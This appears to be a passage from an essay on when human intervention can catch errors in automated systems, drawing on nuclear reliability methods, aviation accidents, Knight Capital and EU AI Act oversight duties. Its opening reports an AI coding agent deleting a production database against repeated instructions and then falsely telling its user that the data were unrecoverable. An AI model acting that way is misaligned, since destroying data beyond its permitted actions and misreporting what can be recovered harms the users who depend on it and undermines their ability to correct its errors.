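The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* is unsympathetic to Lemkin, pointing out that Replit's introductory documentation already described the rollback and doubting that a quickly built test project should be called "production". The criticism may be fair to Lemkin, but many people in his position would ask the agent first because it is already open and answers immediately. SaaStr's explanation is that the agent lacked access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's answer.

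His mistake could have made the loss permanent. With a seven-day recovery window like the one Replit now offers, a user who believes a false statement that the data are gone will lose them if he doesn't try to restore them within the week. Someone who has to undo a system's error should therefore use a source other than that system to find out what can be recovered, just as the payment clerk rang the supplier instead of rereading the software's output.

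SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund. Replit also began to separate the development database from the live one, improved its rollback, and announced a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. Of these changes, the separation does most to prevent a repeat, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if it misreads or ignores its instructions. Lemkin had already given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, and they had not stopped it.

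### Backups and staged release

A backup makes a deletion reversible only if it survives whatever destroys the original. The PocketOS backups did not, because one command deleted the data and the backups together. A backup also has to be older than the error, so an organisation that keeps seven days of backups is assuming that someone will notice any damage within that time. Staff should practise restoring from backups so that they find any gaps before an emergency. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its use of delayed deletion, which keeps data for 48 hours after a command to delete it. This helps only customers who notice the error within those 48 hours.

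Backups restore only what an organisation stores, but many errors have effects elsewhere. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs in which teams of AI agents worked on long tasks. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. An AI model classified the failures, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Even so, returning an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo its effects elsewhere. An email it sent stays sent, and if it no longer has a record of making a payment, it may make it again.

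When a backup can't reverse an effect, organisations can limit how much there will be to undo. They can test a change on a copy of the system that holds no live data, then release it to a few users at first and to more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a shop with 100,000 customers introduces new billing software that charges 1 customer in 100 twice. If the shop starts with 1,000 customers and finds the fault before adding more, it will owe about 10 refunds, compared with about 1,000 if it had switched everyone over at once.

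Staged release works less well for rare errors. If the software overcharges only 1 customer in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that nobody in the first group is affected, in which case the shop will go ahead. Each stage also has to last long enough for errors to appear. A two-week trial in March won't reveal a fault in the statements the software sends in December.

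## Tolerable delay: how long an error can run

A person who sees an error and knows how to undo it still has to do so before it becomes irreversible. The time she has starts when the error occurs, even if she notices it later.

The payment clerk passed this test easily, since she needed less than two and a half hours and had two days. Many backstops have a much smaller margin, and the margin varies from one error to the next.

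### Why averages mislead

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a person always takes 10 minutes to correct an error, and that she has 30 minutes to correct half of the errors and 5 minutes to correct the other half. She has 17.5 minutes on average, which is more than she needs, but she is too late for half of the errors. The relevant measure is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available.

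Analysts at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, try to estimate that probability for power plant crews. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, describes how they compare the spread of both times instead of two single figures. Crews' times generally fit a lognormal distribution, in which most crews finish fairly close to the median but a few take very much longer. If *m* is the median time required, *r* is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, and *t* is the time available, then

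P(too late) = 1 − Φ(1.645 × ln(*t*/*m*) / ln *r*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

In an invented example, a crew task has a median time of 10 minutes and a limit of 20. If *r* is 2, 5% of crews will be too late. This rises to 26% if *r* is 6, even though the mean time is then only about 18 minutes. To bring the failures back down to 5%, the designers would have to give the crews an hour.

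Both ratios come from Chang. In one set of experiments the ratio reached six, while two seems a reasonable bound for long tasks. A preliminary analysis found the widest spread in control-room tasks that take less than about 20 minutes, so crews' times are hardest to predict when there is least time to spare. *InSight-R* (2025), a study of operators' task times, sets the ratio at only 1.585, using a rule from the NRC method's technical basis. With that ratio, fewer than 1% of the crews in the example would be too late. An analyst can therefore change the estimated share of late crews nearly fortyfold by changing the assumption about the slowest crews while keeping the same median.

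There is little evidence for choosing among these ratios. Chang reports few data on tasks outside the main control room and little information on how the time available varies, so for now he recommends treating that time as fixed. This is a serious gap because crews can lengthen or shorten the time they have, for example by adjusting the flow of water.

Having enough time doesn't guarantee success either. In the simulator training that Chang describes, one crew out of fourteen failed to notice that a cooling pump had stopped, even though there were no other alarms to distract them. The NRC method counts such failures separately from running out of time. If *Pc* is the chance that a crew fails to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and *Pt* is the chance that it runs out of time, the overall chance of failure is 1 − (1 − *Pc*)(1 − *Pt*). With invented values of 7% for *Pc* and 5%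 for *Pt*, the crew fails about 12% of the time.

### SPAR-H: a price for lost minutes

SPAR-H is a simpler method that NRC analysts use when they have no distribution of times. They start from a standard error probability, which is 0.01 for diagnosis (all the thinking up to the decision) and 0.001 for action (carrying out the decision, for example by turning a dial). They then multiply it by factors for conditions such as stress, training and available time.

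Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, tell analysts to set aside enough time for the action first and treat the rest as time for diagnosis. Suppose, as an invented example, a crew needs 10 minutes to act, including a small margin, and an average crew needs 24 minutes to diagnose the problem. If every other condition is normal, the method's own multipliers give the following results.

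| Time available | Left for diagnosis | Level | Multiplier | Diagnosis error | Total with action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes | 16 minutes | Barely adequate | 10 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 36 minutes | 26 minutes | Nominal | 1 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 50 minutes | 40 minutes | Extra | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 1 day | Nearly a day | Expansive | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

Losing 10 of the 36 minutes raises the chance of failure from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. Extending the time from 50 minutes to a day reduces that chance much less, because most of the remaining risk comes from slips in carrying out the action, which extra thinking time does not prevent. If the crew cannot diagnose the problem in the time it has, analysts set the probability of failure at 1.

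The multipliers are less well supported than the table suggests. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method’s Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the time levels to THERP, an older handbook method that estimated how often crews would fail to diagnose an event within 20 minutes, 30 minutes, an hour or a day. The standard value comes from a rule of thumb that operators should have 30 minutes before they must act. Boring and Blackman also say that the developers relied on expert judgement, with no direct link to data, when they added credit for favourable conditions.

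Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, consider the method too optimistic at both ends. They call the multiplier of 0.01 very optimistic, and they propose 50 instead of 10 for crews under extreme time pressure, since THERP gives a failure rate of one half for diagnosis within 10 minutes. The first row of the table supports them. A crew that normally takes 24 minutes would usually fail if it had 16, yet SPAR-H gives a failure probability of only 1 in 10. The best defence of the lower figure is that people can hurry. Whaley and colleagues define the normal time as what a systematic and thoughtful decision takes, and they presume that crews can decide very quickly when they must. But a crew that hurries may skip the check that would have revealed a wrong diagnosis.

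Time pressure is also hard to separate from stress, which has its own multiplier. Laumann and Rasmussen cite a finding that analysts' ratings of the two factors correlated at 0.67 for diagnosis, which suggests that some analysts count the same problem twice. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) objects to any fixed multipliers because stress and understanding change during an event and affect each other.

The method's estimates also jump at thresholds. "Extra" time requires more than 30 minutes for diagnosis, so in the example a crew with 39 minutes in total has a failure probability of 0.011 and a crew with 41 minutes has 0.002. People's reliability doesn't change that much in two minutes, and Whaley and colleagues warn analysts against such precision. SPAR-H can show roughly how much a lost margin matters, but a designer who is two minutes short shouldn't keep redoing the estimate until it passes.

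### Four seconds in the cockpit

When Boeing assessed the safety of the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would respond to a fault faster than real crews did. A system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing expected that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself and counter it, if necessary by cutting the power to its electric motor.

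The 2020 final report of the US House transportation committee states that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. It also reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. One slow response can't establish how often pilots would be slow, but it shows that four seconds was not a safe upper limit, even for an expert.

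The simulator tests behind the assumption were also too easy. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser's movement without the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, the same bad sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to pick out one problem from several.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The Lion Air captain countered the nose-down movements more than twenty times in a flight of about twelve minutes, but neither pilot worked out what was causing them. Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. They cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The four-second figure described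 a first reaction, but the Lion Air crew also needed time to understand the fault, and twelve minutes was not enough.

The Ethiopian crew got further and cut the power to the stabiliser, but this left it where MCAS had put it. They were then flying too fast to move it back by turning the trim wheel by hand. Delay had made the remedy harder to use, so a time budget for intervention has to allow for how much harder the action becomes while people work out that they need it.

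### When harm doubles

Some harm builds up at a steady rate, like water filling a basement, while other harm grows faster as it accumulates. For example, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next has more computers to spread from after every copy.

If harm starts at *H* and doubles every *D* minutes, it reaches *H* × 2^(*t*/*D*) after *t* minutes. Setting this equal to the acceptable limit *L* and solving for *t* gives

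tolerable delay = *D* × log₂(*L*/*H*).

Suppose people can accept harm up to 1,000 times the starting amount, which is about ten doublings. If harm doubles every 5 minutes, they have about 50 minutes to intervene, which may be enough to phone an expert. If it doubles every 30 seconds, they have about 5 minutes.

Accepting more harm gives people little extra time. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 times the starting amount adds one doubling, which is 5 minutes in the slow case and 30 seconds in the fast one. Catching the error early helps more. If an alarm sounds only when harm has reached 100 times its starting level, nearly seven of the ten doublings to the 1,000-times limit have passed, and people have about 17 minutes left in the slow case and 100 seconds in the fast one.

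The formula describes early growth. A program that copies itself eventually runs out of computers to infect, and the doubling slows. By then, the harm may far exceed any limit people would have accepted.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Harm that grows at a steady rate can also grow too fast for people to stop it in time. In late July 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American firm that traded shares for customers, made a mistake while installing new software on the system that sent its orders to the market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), some orders then triggered an old, defective function that Knight had left in place. The function could not recognise when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

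During the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August, the system sent over 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault ran. This is only an average, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could get rid of shares it had never meant to hold. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). If Knight could have absorbed a loss of, say, $50 million, its staff would have had about five minutes to stop the system.

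Knight Capital's staff could have had more time to respond, starting before the fault had cost the firm anything. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the system sent employees 97 automated emails identifying an error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them on arrival.

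Once trading began, the staff had to find the fault while it was running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, and this made the defective function run on those servers too. People who have to act before they understand a problem need an action that can't make it worse.

### Waiting in line

A reviewer can work fast and still respond late if other cases are ahead of the one that matters. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random at an average rate of *a* per hour, and one reviewer clears them in order at an average rate of *c* per hour. The time she needs for each case also varies at random. The average time from a case's arrival to its clearance is then 1/(*c* − *a*) hours.

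Suppose she can clear 12 cases an hour, or one every 5 minutes. If 6 cases arrive each hour, the average case is finished 10 minutes after it arrives. If 11 arrive, it takes 60 minutes, even though she works at the same speed and still has a few spare minutes every hour. If 12 arrive, the queue tends to grow without limit.

The chance of missing a deadline rises just as steeply. In this model, the probability that a case takes longer than *t* hours is e^(−(*c* − *a*)*t*). If errors have to be fixed within half an hour, she misses 5% of the deadlines at 6 arrivals an hour and 61% at 11. Five extra false alarms an hour would be enough to cause that increase, so an organisation that makes its alarms more sensitive can correct fewer errors in time.

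At 11 arrivals an hour, adding a second reviewer who works at the same speed cuts the average time from 60 minutes to a little over 6. Each reviewer is then idle for more than half the day, and that idle time makes a quick response possible. An organisation that sees it as waste and trims it to save money also removes part of its human backstop.

Real queues differ from the model, mostly for the worse. A faulty program may produce 30 wrong payments at once instead of one every few minutes, and a single reviewer who spends 5 minutes on each would need two and a half hours to check them all. Sorting by urgency helps only if somebody can tell which cases are urgent before examining them. Reviewers can work faster when the queue is long, but then they spend less time looking for errors in each case.

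### Corrections that arrive late

People can also respond in time but correct too much. Suppose a tank is 10 degrees too hot and cooling takes three minutes to show on the thermometer. An operator orders 10 degrees of cooling, sees no change after a minute and orders another 10 degrees, then does the same a minute later. When all three corrections take effect, the tank is 20 degrees too cold.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured this tendency with a board game about selling beer. Four players ran a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they ordered beer from the next player up the chain, and it arrived weeks later. Each case in stock cost 50 cents a week, and each case that a player owed but could not deliver cost a dollar. Customers bought four cases a week until the fifth week, when they began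 buying eight. Only the retailer could see what customers bought.

Customer demand changed only once, yet in the eleven games Sterman analysed, the factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. The teams' costs averaged $2,028, about ten times the $204 that a simple benchmark rule would have achieved. Sterman estimated that players took account of only about a third of the beer they had already ordered but not received. Afterwards, many players blamed wild swings in customer demand, although the swings they had seen came from their own ordering.

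The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delays in a task closer to an emergency. In computer experiments that he reviewed in *Dynamic decision making* (1992), participants played a fire chief who sent units to fight a spreading forest fire and received reports from them. Participants lost more forest when the reports came late. They could have compensated by leaving more decisions to the units, which could see the current state of the fire, but they generally did not, and practice did little to change this.

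The difficulty doesn't come from inexperience alone, although students playing games for small stakes may do worse than experienced operators, and a real distributor can telephone her customers. Someone who sees no effect can't tell whether her correction was too weak or hasn't taken effect yet. If she has time, she can find out by waiting one full delay before she acts again. If the effects become irreversible in half an hour and each correction takes ten minutes to show a result, she will see the results of at most three corrections this way.

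### The safe stop

Most of these problems ease if people can first bring the system to a safe stop and leave it there while they find out what is wrong. Then only the stop, which is the shorter task, has to fit within the original deadline.

Suppose harm doubles every 30 seconds and becomes unacceptable after about 5 minutes. The person on duty needs 30 seconds to notice the problem, 20 minutes to understand it and 10 seconds to press a stop button. If she has to understand the problem before she acts, she will be far too late. If she presses the button as soon as she notices the problem, the harm stops at about two and a half times its starting level, and she can then take 20 minutes to understand what went wrong.

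This only works if she can stop the system without a diagnosis. Nuclear plants use the same idea in their emergency procedures. Laumann and Rasmussen quote SPAR-H's guidance on "symptom-oriented" procedures, which tell operators how to keep up vital functions, such as cooling, without knowing exactly what has happened. SPAR-H halves the probability it assigns to a diagnosis error where such procedures exist. Laumann and Rasmussen object that this reduction should apply only if crews use the procedures well.

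A machine can also stop an error when the deadline is too short for any person to respond. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that Knight's risk-monitoring tool was not linked to its order system, so orders did not stop automatically when the firm passed its preset capital limits. With such a link, staff could have looked for the fault while no orders were going out. Stock exchanges apply the same idea to a whole market when they halt trading.

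Even an automatic stop would have left Knight holding unwanted shares whose price could fall. Many systems stay safe for only a limited time after they are stopped. A reactor goes on producing heat after operators shut it down, so they have to keep cooling it. A car that stops by itself when its driver does not take over may be safe on the hard shoulder but not in the fast lane. An aircraft in flight has no safe stop, and the Ethiopian crew still had to fly theirs after switching off one faulty system. Before relying on a stop, designers therefore need to know how long the stopped state stays safe and whether that is long enough to find the fault.

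Stopping also has to be cheap enough for people to do it while they are still unsure. If a stop costs *C* and prevents a loss of *H* when there is an error, stopping is worthwhile on average whenever the probability of an error exceeds *C*/*H*. If a stop costs 2,000 euros and an uncorrected error costs 100,000, the person on duty should stop the system when she thinks there is more than a 2% chance that something is wrong. At that threshold, about 49 of every 50 stops will be unnecessary. If her manager reprimands her for each of them, she will learn to wait until she is sure, which leaves her less time to act.

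## How the three conditions depend on one another, and what they leave out

A stop button gives people time to think only if someone notices the problem and presses the button, and the button works. The conditions for relying on human intervention depend on one another and on the person intervening. Anyone who argues that a system is safe because a person can intervene is therefore making several claims.

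### The five premises

The argument holds only if all of these are true:

1. Someone who can act sees the error.
2. She sees it in time.
3. She chooses the right response.
4. Her choice takes effect.
5. The response prevents or undoes the harm.

The first, second and fifth premises correspond to visibility, tolerable delay and reversibility. The third and fourth concern the judgement and power of the person intervening. All five held for the payment clerk, who got the wrong payment cancelled before any money moved.

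Each premise can hold for some errors and fail for others. Let *s*, *t*, *c*, *e* and *u* be the shares of the potential harm for which the five premises hold, each counted only among the harm for which the earlier ones held. Then

share of harm averted = *s* × *t* × *c* × *e* × *u*.

If each factor is 0.9 (the figures here are invented), the product is about 0.59, so a backstop who does well at every step still lets through about two fifths of the harm. If any one factor is 0.1 and the rest stay at 0.9, the product is about 0.07.

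The weakest factor is the one most worth improving. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the harm averted, while raising another from 0.9 to 1 adds only a ninth. Buying better screens for operators who have no authority to stop anything will therefore avert very little additional harm.

### Why the factors move together

The product is exact only if each factor is measured on the cases that got through the earlier steps. A company is more likely to run separate tests of whether staff notice errors and how fast they respond, and multiplying those results can give a misleading figure.

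Suppose people must succeed at five steps to stop an error, and half of all errors are easy and half are hard. People succeed at every step with the easy ones, and 80% of the time at each step with the hard ones. The average success rate at each step is then 90%, so people would stop 59% of errors if failures at different steps were independent. They stop 66% instead, because the failures all occur with the hard errors. But if each hard error does nine times as much harm as an easy one, people prevent only 39% of the harm.

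Hard cases tend to be hard in several ways at once. A confusing emergency hides the error, lengthens the diagnosis and makes a wrong choice more likely. Some factors also trade off against each other. The payment clerk could have saved fifty minutes by not ringing the supplier, but then she would have had to guess which account number was right.

### When one condition can stand in for another

When an error is easy to undo, the tolerable delay is longer. Because the bank could recover the money, the clerk's company had until Wednesday morning to act instead of Monday noon. Easy reversal also reduces the harm from a mistaken intervention, so people can act on weaker evidence.

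More time can in turn make up for poor visibility. If a person has a chance *q* of noticing an error each time she checks, her chance of noticing it within *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 0.3, that is 30% after one check and 83% after five. This assumes that the checks are independent, but someone misled by a screen on Monday may well be misled by it again on Tuesday. If nobody ever looks, the chance of noticing the error stays at zero however much time there is, and nothing else can make up for the lack of visibility.

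Good visibility can make up for poor reversibility, but only before the harm occurs. Nobody can undo a death, but someone who sees the danger early may prevent it. An automatic alarm can also detect the danger, but Bainbridge (1983) asks in *Ironies of Automation* who will notice when the alarm itself isn't working.

### Complexity and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described two features of systems that weaken several of these factors together. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see or follow. It is tightly coupled if one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack.

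Complexity mainly makes errors harder to see and the right response harder to choose. Tight coupling shortens the tolerable delay and makes effects harder to reverse, because trouble spreads before anyone can contain it. Either is easier to manage without the other. The causes of the shortfalls in the Post Office's Horizon system were obscure, but investigators had years to find them. A factory robot about to hit a worker leaves almost no time to intervene, but anyone can see what is wrong. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, operators don't have the time they need to understand it.

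Perrow's best-known case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, which Elish (2019) retells in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Staff had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and these blocked a backup supply.

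The operators had no direct reading of the water level, and the instrument they inferred it from misled them. They thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the safety system had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted.

Perrow called accidents of this kind normal because he concluded that such systems will inevitably have them. Elish's account gives some reason to doubt that this one was inevitable, since the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters and the staff who tested the valves were following instructions that cut corners to save money. The accident is better evidence of how complexity and coupling affect the people in the control room.

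### Interventions that make things worse

At Three Mile Island, the operators knew that something was wrong, and the pumps stopped when they switched them off. The third premise failed because the operators made the wrong choice, and that choice took effect because the fourth premise held. A journalist who had covered the accident said in a 1999 documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

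The product of five factors can't be negative, so it leaves out the harm a person does by intervening wrongly. Suppose a system makes a harmful error in 1 of 100 runs, each error does 100 units of harm, and a human backstop prevents 59% of that harm, or 59 units per 100 runs. If she also interferes wrongly in one of the 99 good runs and does 60 units of harm, the system would be slightly safer without her.

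This doesn't mean that the operators should simply have trusted the machine. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot could not continue without the readings, so the pilots had to take over. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and at first there was enough height to do so. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

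The stall warning was part of the problem because it stopped when the angle became extreme and the computer treated the reading as invalid. If a pilot then lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to trigger it. The pilots also could not feel each other's inputs through the controls, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back.

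### Skill that fades without practice

The two junior pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft, and Elish reports that some accounts cite their lack of practice as a main reason they failed to recover. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described the problem in industrial plants 26 years earlier. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. An operator who only monitors gets no practice at taking over, so a former expert may perform like a beginner when something has gone wrong and the task needs more skill than usual.

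She also lacks a sense of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense. A person who has to take over at once must act on much less information. Automatic control can make this worse by compensating for a fault until it no longer can, which hides the trend that would have warned her.

Part of the benefit of a more reliable system can disappear in this way. Suppose a system makes 100 equally harmful errors a year and its overseer averts 59% of the harm, leaving the equivalent of 41 errors. Engineers then halve the number of errors to 50, but the overseer's skill and attention fade until she averts only 18% of the harm, again leaving the equivalent of 41 errors. These figures are invented, and a real overseer's performance may decline much less, but a company that counts only the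 system's errors would not notice the decline.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, where that is impractical, giving them practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training also has to cover general strategies. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

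She also opposes making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That is a reasonable objection to planting errors without telling anyone. The objection is weaker if reviewers know some cases are tests, because they can then attribute a planted error to the tester instead of the system.

Much of her argument rests on experience in process plants. More recent evidence comes from medicine. Gaube and colleagues warn that using AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, citing a 2025 observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

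### Authority and the will to stop

A skilled person who sees the error may still do nothing. Gaube and colleagues list authority and willingness among the things an overseer needs, and they warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting a machine's output quickly. When they applied their framework to a hiring example, they also found that the company's two official overseers could each assume the other was responsible.

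Rules meant to make people careful can discourage them from acting. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that people who must write a report each time they override a system may let a doubtful output stand. The paper also describes a manager who has to prevent unfair hiring decisions while inviting only the best candidates to interview. Her two duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

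People intervene more readily when doing so takes little effort and causes little disruption. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) argues that an emergency stop is not enough, because it ends the whole process. It proposes controls that let people start, end and revise an intervention easily. For instance, a driver could pause automatic parking while a group of small children walks past, then let the car continue.

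Operators can also be too willing to intervene. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched it to manual control.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these needs into legal duties. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, credit, education and the courts. Companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

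The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table compares that list with the five premises.

| Premise | What Article 14(4) asks for |
|---|---|
| She sees the error | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias |
| She sees it in time | Nothing about how long overseers have or need |
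| She chooses the right response | Covered only by the same duties of understanding |
| Her choice takes effect | Overseers can disregard or override the output, or stop the system |
| The response prevents or undoes the harm | Overseers can reverse the output, and stopping leaves the system in a safe state |

The missing response time is a serious gap, since human intervention often fails because it comes too late. Reversing an output also may not undo its effects. A bank can reverse a wrongful mortgage refusal after a month, but the applicant may have lost the house by then.

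Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains that these overseers may be employees or outsiders. People who use a system privately have no duty to assign oversight. Lauber-Rönsberg also asks who should oversee a product that has no deployer, such as a smart toy.

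The duties for systems in the sectors listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Bauer writes that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, came into force six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products, now apply from 2 August 2028.

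Simply adding a person doesn't free a company from these duties. Bauer reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines keep a system in the high-risk class if that person can't overturn its output in practice.

### Oversight as permission, and the overseer as scapegoat

A rule that requires human oversight can do harm even when the overseer catches some errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents. He argues that most research finds that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. Governments can then use the policies to justify faulty or controversial algorithms, while responsibility for the harm shifts to the staff who operate the algorithms.

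The second part of his argument applies even if oversight does some good. Suppose an algorithm would do 100 units of harm a year without oversight and 41 with it. If the government would have used the algorithm anyway, oversight prevents 59 units of harm. But if the government would have rejected the algorithm without the promise of oversight, the rule has added 41 units. A full comparison would also count the algorithm's benefits and the mistakes of the officials it replaces, which may be worse than the algorithm's.

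Green proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all and give evidence that any planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. He would rule out algorithms that violate fundamental rights, however good the oversight.

Elish looks at who takes the blame after a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who protects a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over. At Three Mile Island, early headlines blamed human error, and the poor design of the control room was mentioned much further down in the reports.

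In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a person, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver bore some of the blame, because she had been looking down shortly before the crash, possibly at a video. But Uber had given her a job that consisted mostly of watching a car drive itself, and decades of vigilance research suggest that people do this badly.

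Elish's evidence consists of a few famous accidents and mostly American press coverage, which can't show how often operators are blamed for a machine's failures. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to its software and manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had spent months on the cause by the time the story became public.

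### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues agree that much oversight fails, but they think it is too early to give up on it because researchers have not settled what would make it effective. They propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or its effects. She needs epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the situation and what would help. She also needs the self-control to decide on an action and carry it out, and fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk.

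On their account, the first three are also the conditions for moral responsibility. They can therefore reply to Elish that an overseer who lacked any of the three was not responsible for preventing the harm, even if newspapers blamed the overseer. One of their examples of lost self-control is a job overseeing autonomous vehicles so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. They caution that their account of responsibility is not a blueprint for the law, so it would not necessarily protect the overseer in court.

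They counter Green with studies in which people did catch automated errors, and with designs that help people do so. In one design, the machine produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine acts on it, and if it has several, a person picks from them. This made decisions more accurate for certain tasks, but nobody checks the machine's answer when the set contains only one and it is wrong.

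These results show that oversight can work in some settings, which is compatible with Green's claim that it usually doesn't. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power or knowledge is enough in a given case, so a company could nominally meet all four conditions with very little of each. The conditions are most useful as a list of things to test, which Green's first stage needs. They don't answer his objection that some systems should not be used even with an excellent overseer.

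Gaube and colleagues take the same approach further in their framework, which includes a template for an organisation to record who watches for what, who may intervene and how. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm. They concede that having overseers guarantees nothing and that standard methods may not be enough to test whether oversight meets the legal requirements.

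They also leave open what an organisation should do when effective oversight isn't possible. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge argued that the system needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the system if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

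## Traffic control: visible errors and little time

Air traffic control has an automatic response of this kind, but only as the last of several layers. Controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart while there are minutes to spare, and a device in the cockpit issues commands when only seconds remain. Human intervention has a big advantage here because controllers can see the distance between two aircraft shrinking on radar. Until the aircraft collide, a climb or descent undoes the error completely, but controllers have little time to order one.

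### What five miles are worth

Controllers work to separation standards, the minimum distances they must keep between aircraft. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of a 2002 collision, gives the normal minimum in Zurich's upper airspace at the time as 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Such standards let controllers measure the danger, but leave them little time to respond. Two airliners crossing at right angles at cruising speed approach each other at about 0.2 nautical miles a second, so they close a gap of 5 nautical miles in about 25 seconds.

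Controllers therefore need to spot a conflict before the aircraft lose separation. Software called a short-term conflict alert helps by projecting the radar tracks forward. In Zurich, a visual alert appeared two minutes before two aircraft would come within 6.5 miles of each other, and an acoustic alarm sounded once they were that close.

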